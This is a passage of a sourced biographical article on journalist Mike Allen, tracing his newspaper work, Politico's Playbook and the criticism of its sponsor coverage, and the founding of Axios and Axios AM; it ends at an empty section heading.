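# Mike Allen's career in journalism, from Politico Playbook to Axios and its columns on AI

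## Newspaper and magazine reporting before Politico

Mike Allen is an American political reporter who has spent most of his career covering presidents, candidates and the people who work for them. He is best known for two daily email newsletters: Playbook, which he created at the political news company Politico in 2007, and Axios AM, which he has written since January 2017 at Axios, a company he co-founded. He and Jim VandeHei, another Axios co-founder, also write "Behind the Curtain", a column that has often covered artificial intelligence since 2023. Allen was 42 when Politico launched and had already worked for four newspapers and a weekly magazine.

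The best guide to Allen's early years is *A Compulsion To Know* (2000), Brent Cunningham's profile in the Columbia Journalism Review. Allen graduated from Washington and Lee University in Virginia in 1986 and spent a year at the Free Lance-Star in Fredericksburg, where he covered schools and rural local governments. He then spent nine years at the Richmond Times-Dispatch. He covered Governor Douglas Wilder and the Senate candidate Oliver North there, and cultivated police sources by riding along on overnight patrols, according to Politico's *Mike Allen*, a later staff biography. He was also a stringer for the New York Times, an outside contributor who files stories while employed elsewhere. Short biographies tend to jumble these employers. The Aspen Security Forum's *Mike Allen*, a speaker's biography, lists them from Time magazine back to the Times-Dispatch and doesn't show that he worked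 for the Washington Post twice.

The Post hired him in 1996 to cover Virginia. A year later he left for the New York Times, so sure he would stay there that he threw away his clippings. He covered the city council and Mayor Rudy Giuliani, then ran a one-man bureau in Hartford, Connecticut. In 1999 the Post persuaded him to return by offering him a place on its national staff. Both papers carried his byline on 4 November 1999, so he must have switched around then.

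On 7 August 2005, Talking Points Memo's *Editors’ Blog* (2005) passed on a report that Allen had accepted a job covering the White House for Time. Adweek's *Confirmed* added that he would start later that month, replacing John Dickerson, who had left for Slate. By 27 September he was on the radio as Time's White House correspondent, in Fresh Air's *Time Asks Who Is the Next Mike Brown* (2005). He was still writing for the magazine in August 2006. Adweek's *Mike Allen* reprinted an undated press release that announced his departure and gave 23 January 2007 as the coming launch day of his new employer. He therefore left Time in the second half of 2006 or, at the latest, the first weeks of 2007.

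### Detail, speed and surplus

Allen collected far more material than a newspaper could print, and much of what is distinctive in his early work comes from that. He wrote that Senator John McCain bought extra-sharp cheddar at Calef's Country Store in New Hampshire, where another reporter might have written only that he bought cheese. Allen told CJR that drinking a beer is a different experience from drinking an Iron City or a Tsing Tao. One Friday, while he worked in New York, he drove about six hours to Richmond for a colleague's farewell party. He was back on Saturday in time to report and write 1,100 words for the Sunday paper on Giuliani's crackdown on sex shops. At one shop on Eighth Avenue, he noticed customers walking past the new T-shirts and pen sets to reach the 25-cent video booths. Readers could judge from this how well the crackdown was working without Allen offering an opinion.

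In the autumn of 1999, The Washington Post added an afternoon online edition with a deadline around noon, Eastern time. When Allen was on the West Coast with a campaign, he wrote for it before the press bus left at about 7:30 in the morning, reasoning that no event would take place before the deadline. When Giuliani withdrew from his Senate race in May 2000, Allen wrote four successive versions of the story for the website and a 35-inch article for the paper, all in six hours. Maralee Schwartz, the Post's political editor, said that he wrote for the site every day and that some of those stories never ran in print.

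Allen also faxed and emailed articles from all sorts of publications to friends and acquaintances at all hours. Bob Kemper, a political reporter at the Chicago Tribune, received them at three and five in the morning. Cunningham met Allen twice for the profile, was handed a stack of things to read each time, and apparently joined the mailing list too. The habit resembles Playbook, in that one man chooses what other people ought to know and gets it to them before the working day. Cunningham described it seven years before the newsletter existed, so hindsight can't have coloured his account. But the early mailings had no advertisers or fixed hour, and they consisted largely of other people's work.

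Writing for another paper once got Allen into trouble. In Richmond he proposed a story about the refusal of Wilder, Virginia's first African American governor, to attend a fundraiser known as the Confederate Ball. The Times-Dispatch turned it down, so Allen wrote it for the New York Times. The Times distributed it on its wire service, and the Virginian-Pilot, a direct rival of the Times-Dispatch, ran it on the front page under Allen's name. He called the outcome unintended and distressing.

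### The Bradley campaign

Allen's first big national assignment was covering Bill Bradley, the former senator and basketball star who challenged Vice President Al Gore for the Democratic nomination in 2000. He prepared by reading old profiles of Bradley the athlete at the Library of Congress. From these he developed the thesis that older Americans expected a magic connection with Bradley but did not get it from him as a candidate.

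Allen's stories made the case by describing how Bradley behaved. In November 1999 he described Bradley sucking vitamin C drops and pulling his hands from his jacket pockets, leaving the flaps tucked inside. His story of 13 February 2000 opened in a Los Angeles middle school, where Bradley had gone to promote gun control. Bradley told the 23 pupils to keep going and left without sitting or bending down to speak to any of them. Allen then asked what had become of the guns.

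John Harris, a friend and Post colleague who later co-founded Politico, said Allen was the first reporter to capture Bradley's personality and its political defects. Their friendship means that praise needs some discounting. Time's *A Sense of Where You're Not* offers a second explanation of Bradley's defeat. In it, a member of the campaign recalled that Gore had attacked Bradley over the public health programmes Medicare and Medicaid, and that nobody on the team was skilled at hitting back. Bradley had also decided on restraint, for fear of alienating his supporters. The two explanations are compatible, but the classroom scene, which can only show what Bradley was like in person, can't explain why his campaign let a damaging attack go unanswered.

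The campaign eventually threw Allen out in a dispute about the terms on which politicians talk to reporters. *On the record* means the reporter may publish the words and name the speaker. *On background* means the reporter may publish the words but not the name, and usually substitutes a vague description such as "senior administration official". *Off the record* means the reporter may not publish the words. Politicians enforce these terms mostly by refusing to talk again to reporters who break them.

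Bradley's staff regarded everything on the campaign plane as off the record. Allen wrote a story for the Post's website about Bradley entertaining reporters on board by mimicking Gore and pretending to have a heart attack. Bradley's health was a campaign issue at the time. Allen had not been on the plane but had heard about it from reporters who were. The campaign considered the story a violation of the understanding and withdrew his credentials.

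"How can something be off the record when you weren't there?" Allen asked. He seems to be right that he broke no promise, since he had made none. But the off-the-record rule covered the passengers, and he could publish only because they talked. The rule would protect nobody if any reporter on the plane could pass such material to a colleague who wasn't aboard. Still, a candidate who acts out a heart attack for a cabin full of journalists, while voters are wondering about his health, has a poor claim to secrecy. Cunningham quoted nobody from the campaign on the matter, so its side of the argument is thin. Allen said that it had been a tense time and that everyone had moved on.

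### The Thanksgiving flight to Baghdad

Four years after the Bradley dispute, in which he published something others had agreed to keep quiet, Allen agreed to keep a secret himself. On 26 November 2003, the day before Thanksgiving, he was standing outside the school in Crawford, Texas, that housed the press when President George W. Bush was at his ranch. A White House aide waved him into a pickup truck. Four days later, in CNN's *Bush Makes Surprise Visit to Baghdad; Interview With Darrell Hammond* (2003), Allen described what happened next. The aide drove him to a parking lot behind a church, where Dan Bartlett, the White House communications director, told him that the president was going to Baghdad. Allen could not tell his editors or family. He suggested telling the editors only that "the pool is moving", but time ran out before he and Bartlett could agree on wording.

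The pool is a small group of journalists who travel with the president on behalf of the rest of the press. This one had 13 members: five reporters, a three-person television crew and five photographers. Allen was the only newspaper reporter. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Can You Keep a Secret?*, officials asked the journalists to hand over their phone batteries and flew them out of Texas with the window shades down. At Andrews Air Force Base, near Washington, they changed planes inside a hangar for the ten-and-a-half-hour flight to Iraq.

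*Press Gaggle by Dan Bartlett* (2003), the American Presidency Project's transcript of a briefing on the flight to Baghdad, records reporters asking to send their stories to their editors from the ground under an embargo. The editors would have to hold the stories until a set time. One reporter worried that whoever reached a phone first would have a competitive advantage. Bartlett promised to see what he could do. Nobody filed until the plane had left Baghdad and climbed above 10,000 feet.

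The transcript also shows how an official could speak on background. Bartlett answers questions about the dinner and the troops under his own name. After a row of asterisks, a "senior administration official" takes questions about fighter escorts and the vice president's whereabouts. After a second row, Bartlett is named again. The official is almost certainly Bartlett. Everyone in the cabin could see who was speaking, so the label hid the official's identity only from the public.

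Some journalists thought the pool should not have kept the secret. In an essay archived at the University of Leeds, Tom Rosenstiel of the Project for Excellence in Journalism objects that reporters cannot decide that lying is acceptable when it serves a good cause. Daniel Klaidman, Newsweek's Washington bureau chief, appeared with Allen on CNN and defended the secrecy as a brief deception that protected the president's safety. By Allen's account, "lying" is too strong a word for what he did, because his editors did not expect to hear from him until after the holiday and he never had to tell anyone anything false. The White House did deceive the reporters left behind in Crawford, by giving them the menu for a family dinner that Bush would not attend.

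Jay Rosen, who chaired the journalism programme at New York University, made a better objection in On the Media's *Fowl Play*. He argued that the trip could not have happened without the press's silence, which made the reporters its co-producers. Bartlett had conceded as much on the plane when he said that they would turn around if the news broke. Bush did too on the flight home, when he thanked the pool for "honoring the confidentiality necessary to pull this off" (White House, *President Discusses Trip to Iraq with Reporters*, 2003). It is hard to see what else a reporter in that parking lot should have done, and Rosen did not claim that refusing would have been better. He objected that journalists talked as if they had merely covered the event. When the interviewer asked Allen whether the White House had used the press for a photo opportunity, he relayed what Democratic strategists and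 the White House each thought of the trip but did not give his own view.

On Thanksgiving evening, before the Post printed the story, the Drudge Report, a widely read news site, posted Allen's raw notes. A contributor to the discussion site MetaFilter apparently preferred the notes, comparing them to a script from the television drama "The West Wing" and calling the finished article "stripped-down" (*Bush in Baghdad, Behind the Scenes*, 2003).

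A week later Allen re-examined the most famous picture of the trip, in which Bush holds a golden roast turkey on a platter. It had struck him as too perfect for an army dining hall. He found that the turkey was a decoration for the serving line and that the troops had eaten from steam trays. According to CBS News' *Bush's Baghdad Bird A Decoration*, the White House replied that a contractor had supplied the turkey and that officials had not known it would be there. Military sources told Allen that such turkeys were standard at holiday meals. He said on CNN (2003) that the story "pulled the curtain back just a little bit" on how carefully the White House controlled its images.

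*The Turkey Non-Story* (Sullivan, 2003) approvingly quoted the verdict of the Post's ombudsman, the editor who handles readers' complaints. He found that Allen had not shown that the turkey was a sign of deliberate staging, and should have set down the details and let readers decide. That criticism seems fair, and the approach it recommends is close to how Allen usually worked. Allen's article also contained stronger material. The White House had told reporters that a British Airways pilot spotted Air Force One in flight and asked about it by radio. Officials then changed the story, and the airline denied the new version as well, as Talking Points Memo's *Editors' Blog* (2003) noted. People mostly remembered a plastic turkey instead, which Allen had never reported. An Australian columnist counted more than 70 repetitions of the error in three years, according to The Washington Times (2013).

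The AP reported that in 2004 the White House Correspondents' Association gave Allen its $1,000 Merriman Smith Award, which honours presidential coverage under deadline pressure, for his reporting on the trip. He had been unable to call his newsroom for more than 13 hours. Allen was on the plane by luck, as he had been about to fly to North Carolina. Newsweek's correspondent missed the trip because she was already on her way home.

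### Access, and the limits of the daily story

*Access journalism* is a critical name for reporting that depends on good relations with powerful sources and may go easy on them. Officials choose whom to talk to, so a reporter who relies on them has a reason to keep them happy. The reporter can soften a story without writing anything false, for example by not calling certain critics. Mark Leibovich applied the label to Allen in a 2010 New York Times Magazine profile, though he called it "somewhat loaded". CJR's *The Future?* (2010) discussed the passage with evident distaste for that kind of journalism.

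Before joining Politico, Allen co-wrote a story that no White House would have wanted in print. In September 2003, he and Dana Priest reported that the CIA had asked the Justice Department to investigate whether White House sources had exposed the identity of one of its officers, Valerie Plame. *Mike Allen and Dana Priest*, the Washington Monthly's award citation for the story, describes it as an inquiry that most Washington journalists had given up on.

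Allen's record at Time is more mixed. *Living Too Much in the Bubble?*, published in September 2005 after Hurricane Katrina, described a rigid and insular White House, largely from insiders' accounts. In a passage reproduced by the blog Daily Kos, an unnamed young aide recalls telling Bush he was wrong and getting yelled at. The aide probably would not have told the story without anonymity, but that anonymity prevents outsiders from checking it or finding out whether he had his own reasons for telling a story that makes him look brave.

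The following August Allen profiled Condoleezza Rice, the secretary of state. Josh Kalven complained in *In profile of Rice, Time's Allen interviewed only friends and colleagues* that the article relied on Bush aides, Bush family aides and Rice's friends, and quoted no criticism from Democrats or foreign policy experts. Kalven was writing for Media Matters, a liberal group that monitors the press for conservative bias, but readers could check his complaint against the magazine. Both articles relied on insiders, but in 2005 they supplied something damaging to the president, while in 2006 they were mostly praising a friend.

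Colleagues also saw that Allen struggled to write the long analytical front-page articles that traditionally made a newspaper reporter a star, according to the magazine profile that CJR quoted. He hated hearing from Post editors that they had no space for his stories. Harris had described his lack of analysis more kindly in 2000, saying that the Post had plenty of people for the big picture and that Allen brought topicality and edge. Allen's move to Time looked odd for the same reason. Talking Points Memo called him consistently good "day in and day out", but doubted that daily, detailed coverage would survive in a weekly that preferred the broad view.

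Allen stayed at Time for less than a year and a half. Allbritton Communications then hired him as chief political correspondent of The Politico, a newspaper and website that could publish at any hour and had plenty of space.

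## How Playbook worked, earned money and drew criticism, 2007–2016

Politico went live on 23 January 2007 as a website and a small free newspaper for people who worked in and around Congress. Robert Allbritton, whose family company owned television stations, paid for it. He had been planning a congressional newspaper, the Capitol Leader, when John Harris and Jim VandeHei came to him in October 2006 with a different idea, according to The New Republic's *The Scoop Factory*. Harris, who ran the Washington Post's political coverage, and VandeHei, who covered the White House there, wanted to build a site that covered only politics and published all day. According to Columbia University's *The Post Counteroffers*, the Post's editors tried to keep them by offering to hire the reporters they wanted and to give them wide freedom on the paper's site. The two men argued about the offer over a weekend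 and announced on Monday 20 November that they were leaving.

Accounts differ on whether Allen was also a founder. Penguin Random House's author page credits him as a co-founder of Politico, and Harris called him a "fellow co-founder" in a 2016 staff memo, which TheWrap printed in full in *Politico Names Mike Allen's Replacements on Playbook*. The same article, in its own text, called him an early hire. VandeHei told a Harvard audience in 2011 that the first conversations were among himself, Harris, Allen and Chris Cillizza, a Post colleague who stayed at the paper. He said Allen joined "from the get go", according to the transcript published by the Shorenstein Center (2012). Fortune (2016) reported that Allen pitched the idea to the Post with Harris and VandeHei. That is hard to reconcile with the Columbia account of the negotiations, which doesn't mention him, or with his job at Time.

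The New Republic dated his arrival to December 2006, after the deal with Allbritton. *POLITICO STAFF* (2007), a list of the launch team, puts him among the staff writers as chief political correspondent, and Enda (2011), in *Politico, Act II*, counted him among the first 12 reporters. He seems to have been a founding member of staff who was in on the idea early but did not raise the money or run the company, though Harris and VandeHei have been happy to share the grander title with him. He did have more say than most reporters. In July 2008 Harris called the newsroom together after a row about the pace of work, and the staff received a memo by Allen on Politico's philosophy. He warned them in capitals that they would not have jobs if they did only what the AP and the New York Times did.

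### From office memo to newsletter

Playbook began as an internal email that Allen sent Harris and VandeHei each day, starting soon after Politico's launch. It contained story tips, links and things to watch for, much like the articles he had long mailed to friends. The first known outside reader was Howard Wolfson, who worked on communications for Senator Hillary Clinton, a politician Politico covered. He saw one of the emails and asked to get it every day, according to an AP report carried by Infotel (2016), and word then spread.

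Allen sent the first public edition on 25 June 2007. Beaujon's *Mike Allen's Last Playbook Is on Sunday* quotes its promise of a "BlackBerry and Treo-friendly peek at the news driving each day". Political staff then read their email on BlackBerrys and Treos, which were phones with small screens.

Nearly two decades later, VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, described Playbook as a deliberate strategy. By their account, most people did their reading early but most reporters didn't start work until ten, so Politico could reach readers first. They may have reasoned that way in 2007, but if an outsider had to ask for the email before anyone thought of offering it, it probably began as a habit and the strategy came later.

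Washington already had morning digests. The Hotline had served the same readers for more than 20 years. The journalism institute Poynter (2010) considered it much more structured and institutional than Playbook, which read like a note from Allen himself. Jacobs, in *Department Of Navel-gazing*, found Playbook jokier than its rivals and usually the first to arrive.

### How an edition came together

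Allen told Mark Leibovich, for the April 2010 New York Times Magazine profile, that people in Washington all wanted to read the same ten stories and that finding them meant reading a thousand. He did much of this work overnight. Ben Smith, then a Politico reporter, recalled flying to New Hampshire with him after the 2008 Iowa caucus. Around dawn, as the other reporters went to bed, Allen sat down in the lobby and began writing that morning's Playbook. Officials and operatives also emailed him things they wanted readers to see. He selected from this material, shortened it, put whole phrases in capitals and broke up the paragraphs to suit a BlackBerry. Leibovich wrote that Allen sent Playbook between 5:30 and 8:30 a.m.

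The edition of 22 July 2010 went out at 7:48 and is preserved in full in *Mike Allen's Playbook 24/7* (Allen, 2010). The main story was Shirley Sherrod, whom the Agriculture Department had forced out and was now trying to rehire. Allen quoted what she had just told the ABC and NBC breakfast programmes, which had been on the air for less than an hour. He also included President Obama's timetable, extracts from Bloomberg, the Financial Times, Time and Politico, a Gallup poll and a list of the best-paid American athletes. A colleague, Tim Alberta, compiled a "speed read" of the front pages, so Allen didn't produce Playbook entirely alone even then. Allen put the label "Behind the Curtain" over a Politico story about the White House and House Democrats, and he and VandeHei later used it as the title of their column.

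Anyone with enough time could have found most of this elsewhere. One exception was an item on the Republican Senate primary in Colorado. An unnamed Republican operative had emailed Allen to call Jane Norton's new advertisement attacking her rival, Ken Buck, "very likely a game-changer". Allen printed the forecast without saying whether the operative worked for Norton, who lost the primary to Buck.

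Democrats and Republicans both supplied Playbook with material. On 9 February 2016, the day of the New Hampshire presidential primary, Allen and his assistant Daniel Lippman ran a section called "First looks". They linked to a video from American Bridge, a Democratic group, that mocked Marco Rubio, and quoted a memo that the Republican spokesman Sean Spicer had not yet sent out about Hillary Clinton's expected defeat.

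That edition is public because somebody at the CIA forwarded it to point out that Playbook had listed a colleague's birthday. The messages now form CIA's *POLITICO Playbook* (2016), a set of released emails. The birthday list has dozens of names, including governors and film actors as well as press secretaries and pollsters, and credits the readers who sent some of them in. Being listed didn't necessarily bring much attention. Poynter's writer sent greetings to a friend whose birthday he had seen in Playbook, where Allen had misspelled her name, and she told him that his was the only message the listing had brought her.

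"Spotted" listed people seen at parties, restaurants and campaign events. Readers supplied these sightings too. The Hillman Foundation's *The Most Important Reporter in America (but only for one news cycle)* reproduces Leibovich's admission that he once emailed Allen after seeing Timothy Geithner, the treasury secretary, collecting kung pao chicken from a restaurant. "West Wing Mindmeld" was more serious, and relayed what the president's aides were thinking. The birthdays and sightings took little effort to gather and probably helped to produce the rest of the newsletter, since a reader who has written in about a birthday may later write in with a story.

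### Who picked it up

Playbook's influence went well beyond its mailing list, because the people who booked television guests and assigned stories were on it. In a passage quoted by Kevin Drum of Mother Jones, Leibovich described how an item in Playbook became a segment on "Morning Joe", the MSNBC breakfast show, and how other cable programmes followed. "Morning Joe" ran ten Playbook segments a week, more than half of them with Allen. The Drudge Report and the Huffington Post linked to Politico's stories, and newspaper editors and network producers checked those sites regularly.

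VandeHei wrote to Leibovich that anyone wanting to shape opinion should "market it through Mikey and Playbook". CJR quoted the remark and added "Yuck." Mark Salter, a former chief of staff to Senator McCain, told Leibovich that Politico had put every bad trend in reporting "on rocket fuel". He meant trivia, gossip, self-promotion and a shorter news cycle. He also asked Leibovich to mention that he liked and respected Allen.

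Drum avoided Playbook because he thought that if everybody in political journalism starts the day with the same ten stories, they will tend to think alike. This seems to me a more serious complaint than Salter's, because it would apply even if Allen's choices were excellent.

Leibovich's profile is more useful for understanding how Playbook worked than for judging its quality. He disclosed that he had worked with Allen at the Post and liked him. Media Matters' *The Politico-ization of the New York Times* complained that in more than 8,000 words he quoted no media critic or journalism professor, and barely considered whether Playbook directed readers to serious reporting or gossip. The profile was still good for business, and two days after it appeared online, Allen reported 7,500 new subscribers.

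### What sponsors paid

Playbook was free to readers and earned money from weekly sponsorships, in which an advertiser paid to place its messages in the newsletter for a week. By 2016, the sponsor's name appeared in the subject line, as in "presented by MetLife", and its messages ran between the news items, set off by asterisks. A July 2010 edition carried two messages from Intel, the first directly below an item about suit jackets left in a bar. Other sponsors included Starbucks and the Catfish Farmers of America.

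Few of these sponsors were trying to sell anything to readers. VandeHei explained at Harvard that Coca-Cola advertised with Politico to improve its reputation among people who mattered in Washington, or to influence a bill. The trade calls this issue-advocacy advertising, and until early 2011 it provided nearly all of Politico's revenue.

Poynter reported in April 2010 that Playbook had more than 30,000 subscribers and that a week's sponsorship cost $15,000. Enda reported 75,000 recipients in late 2011. By November 2013 the weekly price was $35,000, according to The Daily Beast. For 2016, Digiday's *Post-Mike Allen, Politico remakes Playbook for a social media landscape* reported more than 100,000 readers and weekly prices starting at $55,000, and Wang (2016), writing for Nieman Lab, put the top price at $60,000. The last column below multiplies each weekly price by 52.

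| Year | Subscribers | Price of one week | A full year, if every week sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | over 30,000 | $15,000 | $780,000 |
| 2013 | 75,000 in late 2011 | $35,000 | $1.82 million |
| 2016 | over 100,000 | $55,000–60,000 | $2.86–3.12 million |

Between 2010 and 2016, the price of sponsoring Playbook roughly quadrupled, mostly because its subscriber list more than tripled. Sponsors paid at most 50 cents per subscriber per week in 2010 and at most 60 cents in 2016. Even the 2010 sponsorship total was about three times Allen's salary, which the Times had put at more than $250,000.

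Reports from 2016 put Playbook's revenue at about $3 million a year but differed on whether that included its live events. Digiday included them, while TheWrap said event revenue was additional. TheWrap's account seems more likely, because the newsletter alone would bring in nearly $3 million if every week sold at the minimum price Digiday reported. Unsold or discounted weeks would lower that total.

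### Wemple's charge

On 20 November 2013 Erik Wemple, the Washington Post's media critic, called Allen a pioneer of *native advertising*, which is paid material made to resemble the editorial content around it. The label doesn't quite fit, because Playbook's sponsored messages were marked, if only by a line naming the sponsor and some asterisks. Wemple objected mainly to unmarked items that Allen wrote or selected himself and that praised Playbook's advertisers.

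Wemple searched Playbook's archive for the names of its advertisers and compared what he found with their paid messages. For the US Chamber of Commerce, the main business lobby, he printed two items and asked readers to guess which one Allen had written. One promoted the Chamber's agenda for jobs and growth. The other, which was Allen's, announced a two-month road trip to celebrate free enterprise and invited people to vote for the travellers. Sullivan (2013), in *Mike Allen, Busted*, reproduced the pair but mixed them up and had to correct himself. Wemple also listed favourable items about Goldman Sachs, including ones on its help for veterans and small businesses and its business book award. BP received similar treatment. According to Sullivan, Allen reported the promotion of a BP executive, Geoff Morrell, without mentioning that they were apparently close friends.

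Critics of business received less favorable treatment. CJR's *Politico's Mike Allen goes native* (2013) cited Wemple's example of Common Cause, which campaigns for cleaner government. Allen had advised young reporters that if their lead quotation came from Common Cause, they didn't have much of a story.

Wemple showed that paid and unpaid items about one organisation could be hard to tell apart, and that unpaid items carried no notice that their subject was also an advertiser. That is a failing, whatever caused it. But he didn't show that organisations got mentions because they advertised. To show that, he would have needed to compare them with similar companies that never advertised, or with themselves before they first bought ads. Large organisations with a lot to announce, such as the Chamber, BP and Goldman, are likely both to advertise in Washington and to appear in a newsletter that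 runs announcements, even if nobody connects the two. Wemple relied on the archive and had no email or witness describing a deal, so Adweek's headline, *Politico's Mike Allen Will Reprint Your Press Release for Money*, went beyond the evidence.

Salon's *Mike Allen should just admit he does advocacy journalism* (2013) offered another explanation, that Allen favoured his sponsors because he shared their beliefs. This would account for both his criticism of Common Cause and his favourable treatment of the Chamber, but it wouldn't excuse the lack of disclosure.

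Harris refused Wemple an interview and said that the premise was "without merit in any shape or form". VandeHei called the story "nonsense" on the radio. Allen did not respond to the criticism for almost two months. When Wemple approached him after a Playbook event in December, Allen said he had a plane to catch. In January 2014 he sent a statement to the Huffington Post, which Poynter (2014) included in its timeline of the dispute. Allen wrote that Wemple's posts were "false and insulting" and came from an obsessive agenda against Playbook. He said he had published more than eight million words in seven years, including hundreds of announcements from all sorts of groups, and that anyone could select items to support any case. He said his only test for each item was "whether the item would serve the audience".

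Allen's complaint that Wemple picked his examples selectively has some force, because one could find half a dozen kind items about almost anybody in eight million words. The July 2010 edition has no unpaid item about its sponsor, Intel, and links to two damaging stories about BP and the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, though a single edition is weak evidence. Allen's statement would have been much stronger if it had listed harsh items about sponsors, or equally warm ones about groups that never advertised. His complaint that Wemple had an agenda is weaker. Wemple did work for a rival and had once edited a local news site that Allbritton owned. But he had told Enda in 2011 that Politico was a "breathtaking and fascinating thing to see", which makes a vendetta seem unlikely.

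### The Reines emails

Gawker later published evidence that was narrower and harder to explain away. Its *Emails* reproduced messages from the early hours of 8 November 2010 between Allen and Philippe Reines, an aide to Hillary Clinton at the State Department. At 12:37 a.m. Reines sent Allen a blurb, written in Playbook's style, for a National Geographic television documentary about the department. Allen replied "sweet — thanks and congrats" and sent back a shortened version, which kept a joke about cabinet members who would want a film of their own. Reines thanked him but then asked him to remove the joke. Allen answered "gotcha", and the item ran without it.

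Gawker called this ghostwriting. Allen did condense the text, and a television listing is about as harmless as a Playbook item could be. Still, readers learned that the film had screened to "rave reviews" before a standing-room-only crowd, and could not have known that this was the opinion of a man who worked for its subject. Allen also let that man edit the item before publication. Politico replied that the programme was worth flagging, and that Playbook had condensed the information into its usual format "with a link to the outside source". But a link to information about the programme would not have told readers who wrote the item.

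The emails involved no payment, so they don't support Wemple's suspicion about sponsors. But they do show how a newsletter assembled overnight from other people's messages could end up printing a source's words as Allen's. Poynter (2016) judged that Playbook had at times reflected too much of the "log rolling", or trading of favours, between Washington's journalists and politicians, though it called the newsletter's commercial success unassailable.

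### The handover

Allen announced in January 2016 that he would leave Politico that November, but he gave up Playbook about four months early, Talking Points Memo reported. Harris told the staff that both parties' presidential nominees were already settled and that he wanted a new team in place before the election. He chose Anna Palmer, who covered lobbying, and Jake Sherman, who covered the House of Representatives, and kept Lippman to help them.

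Allen's last edition went out on Sunday 10 July, and he left to start a new company with VandeHei. Palmer and Sherman's first edition came out the next morning and broke the news that Paul Ryan, the Speaker of the House, would address the Republican convention. It had colour pictures but otherwise, Wang wrote, looked much as before, with the sponsor's messages still placed between the news items.

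## Founding Axios and writing Axios AM

Allen left Politico with VandeHei and Roy Schwartz, its chief revenue officer, after a quarrel over who should own and run the company. Robert Allbritton held all the stock, while VandeHei, Harris and Allen had only phantom shares. According to Washingtonian's *What Really Happened at Politico*, these entitled each of them to a low-single-digit percentage of Politico's value if certain conditions were met.

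In late summer 2015, Axel Springer, the German publisher that was Politico's partner in Europe, suggested buying a stake in Politico. VandeHei pressed Allbritton to explore a sale, and Allen and Schwartz supported him. Allbritton, who had sold his family's television stations for nearly $1 billion, said he didn't need the money. One of Washingtonian's unnamed sources thought VandeHei wanted a large payout, while another said he wanted capital for Politico's expansion. Axel Springer never made a formal offer, so nobody learned how much the phantom shares would have paid out.

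There were other explanations at the time. HuffPost, which broke the story on 28 January 2016, quoted a source who said Allbritton was fed up with the group's spending. CNN (2016) reported clashes over budgets and expansion, and *Politico Turmoil Intensifies as Co-Founder, Senior Staff Exit* (Ingram, 2016) added a struggle for control of the newsroom. All of these may be true, but ownership probably mattered most to VandeHei. Allbritton told the staff the next day, "The only thing I couldn't give him was ownership", and VandeHei's new company gave shares to every employee. Allbritton sold Politico to Axel Springer in 2021 for about $1 billion.

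Allen, VandeHei and Schwartz had planned to stay at Politico until after the November election. VandeHei and Schwartz instead left that spring, after Harris told the staff in a memo obtained by Fortune (2016) that an earlier exit made sense. Allen left after giving up Playbook. He had been telling people that the new company would not compete with Politico, according to HuffPost's source, but it covered the White House and opened its office two Metro stops from Politico.

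### From a name to a website

VandeHei and Allen announced the name *Axios*, Greek for "worthy", on 30 November 2016. TheWrap's *Politico Duo Reveals Name, Plan for New Media Venture* quoted the mission statement: "Media is broken — and too often a scam". VandeHei complained that publishers chased clicks to sell cheap advertising. WHC Insider's *VandeHei and Allen Announce New Strategy for Media Superiority* (2016) reported that the backers who put in the first $10 million included the venture firms Lerer Hippeau and Greycroft, NBC News, Laurene Powell Jobs's Emerson Collective, and David and Katherine Bradley, the owners of Atlantic Media.

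VandeHei was chairman and chief executive. Schwartz became president and ran the business side. At Politico he had been a driving force behind Politico Pro, an expensive subscription service that by 2016 brought in close to half the company's revenue (Wang, 2016). Allen took the title of executive editor, but his main jobs were to write the morning newsletter and to draw in readers, sources and sponsors. "Mike might be our magnet," a colleague later said. He also interviewed politicians and executives on stage at Axios events.

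Axios sent out its first newsletters on 9 January 2017: Allen's Axios AM, Dan Primack's Pro Rata, on deals, and Vitals, on health policy. AM was short for "All Mikey", according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Axios aims to speak the language of the swamp* (2017). In his first edition, Allen forecast an announcement about a White House job for Donald Trump's son-in-law, Jared Kushner, and Trump made it by the next morning. The website opened on 18 January, two days before the inauguration, with a staff of about 50. That morning's newsletter from Axios (2017) led with an interview Allen and VandeHei had done with Trump the day before.

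### Ten items

In *Axios launches newsletters, gearing up toward a full-fledged site*, VandeHei told Wang (2017) that each item on the site would fit on one phone screen and satisfy a reader who stopped there. Readers who wanted more could open the rest of the story below it on the same page. Axios calls the style Smart Brevity, and in Axios AM Allen combined it with a limit of ten numbered items.

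The labels took time to settle. The second edition, which Axios (2017) sent on 10 January, began with a plain "1." and told readers how to "SOUND SMART". Axios (2017) called the lead "The 1 thing" three days later and "1 big thing" on 18 January. "Sound smart" later became "Be smart". The early editions weren't always brief. The first item on 10 January listed candidates for more than 60 posts in the administration Hillary Clinton would have formed had she won, including a chief of staff for Chelsea Clinton. It listed Philippe Reines, who had once got Allen to cut a joke from Playbook, for counselor.

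By its first anniversary the format was stable. On 9 January 2018 Axios (2018) ran a typical item, number six, under the headline "V.C. getting pickier". The first sentence, credited to Kia Kokalitcheva, an Axios reporter in San Francisco, reports that venture capitalists have become choosier, take longer to invest and write bigger cheques. After the label "Why it matters", a second sentence explains that start-ups find it harder to raise money even though investors have plenty. A third part, "One way to think about it", adds that companies now reach each stage of funding later than they used to. A link marked "Go deeper" follows.

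The item is about 100 words long. It contains no figures, names no investors and gives no opposing view, so a reader who doesn't click through has to take Kokalitcheva's word for all of it. A short item can include more detail. Item nine, on Sinclair Broadcasting's bid for Tribune Media, is somewhat longer and gives the price of the deal and the sums that two Des Moines television stations had earned from political advertising.

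The text after a label doesn't always match it, either. Item three summarises a New York Times article about how the new tax law could encourage companies to build factories abroad. Its "Why it matters" is a quotation about what Republicans had wanted the law to achieve, which is background. The item does include a "counter-argument" from the law's supporters.

Allen still mostly selected other people's work. Six of the ten items that day came from other news organisations and three from Axios colleagues. The lead mixed newspaper reports with what Allen and Jonathan Swan, who covered the White House for Axios, had heard from insiders.

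Axios AM dropped Playbook's social news. The anniversary edition has no birthday list and no sightings of officials in restaurants. BuzzFeed News' *Be Smart*, a January 2018 profile of Allen, described the newsletter as deliberately shorter and breezier than Playbook. Without birthdays and sightings to prompt readers to email him, Allen asked for tips outright in the early Axios editions, often at both the top and the bottom. He had only ten items to fill, which left less room for a second account of the same event, and the last was usually "1 fun thing", such as a college football final.

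### Choosing the lead

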